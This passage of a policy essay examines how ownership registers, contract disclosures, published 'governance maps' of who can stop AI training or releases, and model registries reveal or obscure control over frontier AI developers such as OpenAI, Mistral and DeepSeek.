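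OpenAI's Irish company has a similar problem, because its entry is in the Irish register, which turned down Transparency International's application on the same day. Yet anyone can read OpenAI Ireland's abridged 2024 accounts on Germany's public register of lobbyists. The contrast should narrow a little from July 2027, when the new EU regulation will count members of a foundation's managing board as beneficial owners. If the Irish register applied that rule to the OpenAI Foundation, readers granted access would see the names of the Foundation's directors, who hold the power, instead of local managers.

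The state-aid database ought to matter most for Mistral. Bpifrance, the French state's bank, owns shares in the company and has lent it money, and the French defence ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to use its models. But neither the investment nor the loan is state aid if Bpifrance invested and lent on the same terms as the private investors and banks, and the contract is a purchase rather than aid. A search of the database could therefore find nothing, even though the French government is an investor, a lender and a customer.

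The American contractor question, which identified no one at Larkmoor, works for OpenAI because an entity controls the company. The Foundation chooses OpenAI's board, so OpenAI's government sales company should name the Foundation.

New York will probably learn the most about OpenAI. The February 2026 round valued the company at about $840 billion including the new money, so the 5% stake needed to appear on the state's list cost roughly $42 billion. Nvidia, the main supplier of OpenAI's chips, bought about 3.6% for $30 billion, so it will not be on the list. Amazon's first payment of $15 billion bought less than 2%, but the full $50 billion would buy nearly 6%, so Amazon's inclusion depends on whether OpenAI has met the conditions for the remaining money.

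Past holders are even harder to determine. New York asks for everyone who held 5% in the last five years, but OpenAI's investors held no ordinary shares until October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that they were entitled to a share of the profits, up to 100 times their original investment, and that anything above that went to the charity. OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide what counted as 5% of such a company. They face the same question about the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts those rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

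For Google, the result depends on which company counts as the developer. If it is Google LLC, the owner to name is Alphabet or a holding company that Alphabet owns. If it is Alphabet, nobody holds half the equity, so the list is probably empty. Page and Brin would appear only if the office counted votes and treated the two as acting together.

In February 2025 Governor Hochul banned DeepSeek's app from New York State devices, citing surveillance by a foreign government. Two years later the state will probably have no ownership filing from the company, because the duty to file depends on training computation and revenue. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at the chips' theoretical top speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of New York's threshold. Later models may have used far more, but the company would also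 need $500 million in revenue for the duty to apply.

Yet DeepSeek's registered shareholders are easier to look up than OpenAI's, even though China has a closed political system. China publishes the registered shareholders of its private limited companies on a national website, and commercial databases trace the partnerships behind them. Reporters used these records to work out Liang's 84% stake within days of the company becoming famous. Delaware, where OpenAI Group is incorporated, publishes no such list. The Chinese records have limits, since foreign users sometimes cannot reach the databases and a registered shareholder can be a nominee.

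### Power without shares

Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI explains little about the relationship between the two companies. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and paid in $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026. In the twelve months to that date, it booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about twice its total investment. Its profit from this was less than the revenue, since Microsoft has to build and run the computers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in another $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. The public knows this because accounting rules require Microsoft to report its dealings with a company in which it has a large stake. If Microsoft sold most of its OpenAI shares and kept the contracts, the figures could disappear from its accounts while the dependence remained.

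Part of that revenue is a revenue share, a fixed portion of what a developer takes in from its customers. Unlike equity, it pays out even when the developer loses money. Suppose Larkmoor earns $1 billion in a year and spends $1.5 billion. An investor with 25% of the shares receives nothing, because there is no profit to distribute. A partner with a 20% revenue share receives $200 million, which adds to Larkmoor's loss. The partner also gains if Larkmoor sells more, even at a loss, which a shareholder might oppose.

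Shares of the same size can also carry different rights. OpenAI says all its holders own the same type of traditional stock, but Microsoft's rights if OpenAI were wound up differ from its percentage of ownership. Microsoft therefore calculates its share of OpenAI's results from what it would receive in that event. A list that gave Microsoft 25% would be accurate but would mislead someone who wanted to know what Microsoft would get if OpenAI failed.

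The FTC staff's January 2025 study remains the best evidence of what such contracts contain. The staff found exclusive rights, promises of cloud spending, revenue shares, and access to the developer's technology and confidential business information. They warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider. For example, if a partner provides $2 billion in cloud credits, the developer builds its software around that partner's machines to use them, and moving later takes time and engineering work even if nothing in the contract forbids it.

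The study describes one moment, and the most important partnership in it has changed three times since:

| Term between Microsoft and OpenAI | When the FTC staff wrote | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of computers | Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider | Four days after the study appeared, Microsoft settled for the first right to supply new capacity, and it gave that up in October 2025 |
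| Promised spending | A large part of Microsoft's investment came back to its cloud | OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services |
| Sale of the models | Other businesses could buy direct access only from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud | The two relaxed this in April 2026, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud |
| Revenue share | Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue | It continues until 2030, now with a cap on the total |
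| Use of OpenAI's technology | Microsoft had a licence until 2030 | The licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive |

The October version favoured Microsoft more than the current one does. VectorShift, a software firm that summarised Microsoft's earnings call that month, lists exclusivity and a revenue share lasting until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The companies dropped the AGI condition six months later. A New York ownership statement lasts two years, so even if it covered contracts, it would need a strict duty to report changes. Otherwise readers could see terms that the parties had already rewritten twice.

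Suppliers can finance a developer without making a conventional loan. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for services already supplied. A supplier owed that much is in practice a lender, and it can tighten its terms when it chooses. In October 2025, Nvidia's competitor AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI could buy more of them as it put AMD's chips into service and AMD's share price rose. Ownership rules apply to shares in the developer, so they don't cover a deal in which the developer receives shares in its supplier.

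Siegler (2026) argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that the large technology companies use these investments to hedge their own AI work, and stop short of control only because control would attract attention. That motive is a guess. Buying all of OpenAI would also have been extremely expensive, and a partner may not want responsibility for its losses. But a company that wanted influence without scrutiny would design a similar arrangement, with non-voting shares, a long supply contract and a share of revenue.

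Governments can also have power over a developer without owning shares in it. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, whoever owns them, so a foreign customer can learn little from DeepSeek's shareholder list about whether officials could obtain its data. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar stake in DeepSeek would be too small to appear on a list of owners above 5% or 25%, though Chinese public records would show it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that American officials have legal tools too.

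### A published map of who can stop what

If ownership is an indirect sign of who gives the orders, a rule could require developers to disclose this directly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer publish a "governance map" of who can stop certain actions, who can override that person, and which body must be told of an override. The actions are starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment.

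Each answer needs a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the developer has used or tested in front of an independent observer. A developer that has never stopped anything should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish any response missing one of these elements as a non-answer.

The proposal has three stages. A laboratory could publish the map immediately, without waiting for the other two. A contract would then give an outside supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, the authority to halt the listed actions, and a law would bind developers that refuse to sign. The contract's weak point, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, is that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. Publishing the map places little burden on a company because it discloses how the company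 makes decisions but not what its models can do. Three of the four researchers disclose an interest in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The theories they cite explain why such a system might work, but nobody has tried it on an AI developer.

Unlike the New York filing, a map of OpenAI would show which of the listed holders appoints the board. It would also show the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Transformer reports that the agreement with California requires the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to stay off the company's board. No ownership register has a place to record a committee chair or an attorney general who can enforce a company's commitments.

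Even a correct map of formal powers can mislead readers about what happens under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's charity board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the right to do so, and a map published the week before would have correctly shown that. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs but had no seat on the board that dismissed him. Altman was back in under a week with a mostly new board. This supports requiring a tested way to shut a system down, but a rehearsal would not have shown how staff would react to a real shutdown.

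Existing voluntary documents suggest what answers many developers would give. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety plans of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The plans often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. But it is easy to check whether a plan is missing a name, and a map would have to supply that name.

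Governance was also the area where the typical plan was furthest behind the best practice in the group, at 20% against 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to divide such responsibilities. If so, developers could fill in much of a map without new research, but they may lack a reason to give up the freedom that vague wording leaves them.

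### Registers of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes a different proposal, that each government keep a central database of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, its safety tests, its security measures and basic facts about the developer. Officials could not refuse a registration, because it would not be a licence.

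Ownership laws could borrow the enforcement measures proposed by McKernon and colleagues, who would fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover and require businesses that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $200 million, more than 500 times a full year of New York's daily penalties. The customer check would work even against a foreign developer with no local office, because the law could still be enforced against its customers. This may be the only practical way to enforce the rules against DeepSeek, whose model weights anyone can download, although it would not cover individuals who run the model on their own machines.

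But the proposed entry contains almost nothing about control. "Basic information on the developing organization" might be a name and an address. China already makes companies register public chatbots and publishes lists of them, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Both kinds of list link a model to a company, but a reader who wants to know who controls the company must still use an ownership register, with all the gaps in the table above.

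Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to basing regulation on models. Thresholds based on training compute miss models that become capable by other means, such as taking longer over each answer. People can also dispute what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, perhaps once their annual spending on AI research passes a set amount.

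Their argument is about safety rules, not shareholders, but it suits ownership disclosure well because investors, vetoes and supply contracts belong to a company and change on a different schedule from its models. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory without sales. It might still miss a capable, low-spending competitor, as DeepSeek seemed to be in early 2025. Any size test broad enough to include such a competitor would also cover a great many companies that nobody worries about.

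### What publication could damage

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a governance map "also shows where to apply pressure". An intelligence service that knew which engineer could approve a model's release would know whom to bribe, threaten or hack. The risk is small for directors and chief executives, whose names and powers are mostly public already, but much larger for staff further down. The insistence on naming a person for every decision adds to the risk for those staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the evidence, and the names of people who objected to a decision, with the supervisor. A developer could do the same with the names of operational staff and publish only the office that holds the power.

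A central database can itself become a target. McKernon and colleagues want a registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", yet one entry would describe the security measures around several companies' most valuable files. A government promise of confidentiality depends on ordinary software, and in 2026 a flaw at Companies House exposed directors' data. Information about who controls a company is safer to hold than information about its security, and the two don't need to be stored together.

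Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing what kinds of right a partner holds than to disclosing prices. Microsoft and OpenAI themselves announced the length of their licence, the $250 billion commitment and the existence of a cap on revenue payments, though not its size, and neither seems to have suffered for it. A rule could similarly require developers to disclose whether another company has a veto, an exclusive right or a share of revenue, who that company is and when the right ends. Smaller developers would have more to lose. If Mistral had to publish that one bank could block further borrowing, its next lender could use that in negotiations.

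False reassurance may do more harm than either. New York's list for OpenAI could be entirely accurate and still leave a reader thinking that three shareholders run the company together. The British register could correctly report that OpenAI's subsidiary has no owner. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that most laboratories would answer their questions with fluent, plausible text that nobody could check, and that markets would then treat the matter as settled.

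Some of the gaps in disclosure come from the design of the forms. A blank can mean that the filer looked and found nobody, that the law did not require an answer, or that the filer left something out. The form could require the company to say which applies and why. OpenAI UK Ltd could then explain in one sentence that a foreign charity appoints its parent's board and that the register does not accept foreign charities as owners, which would be far more useful than a blank.
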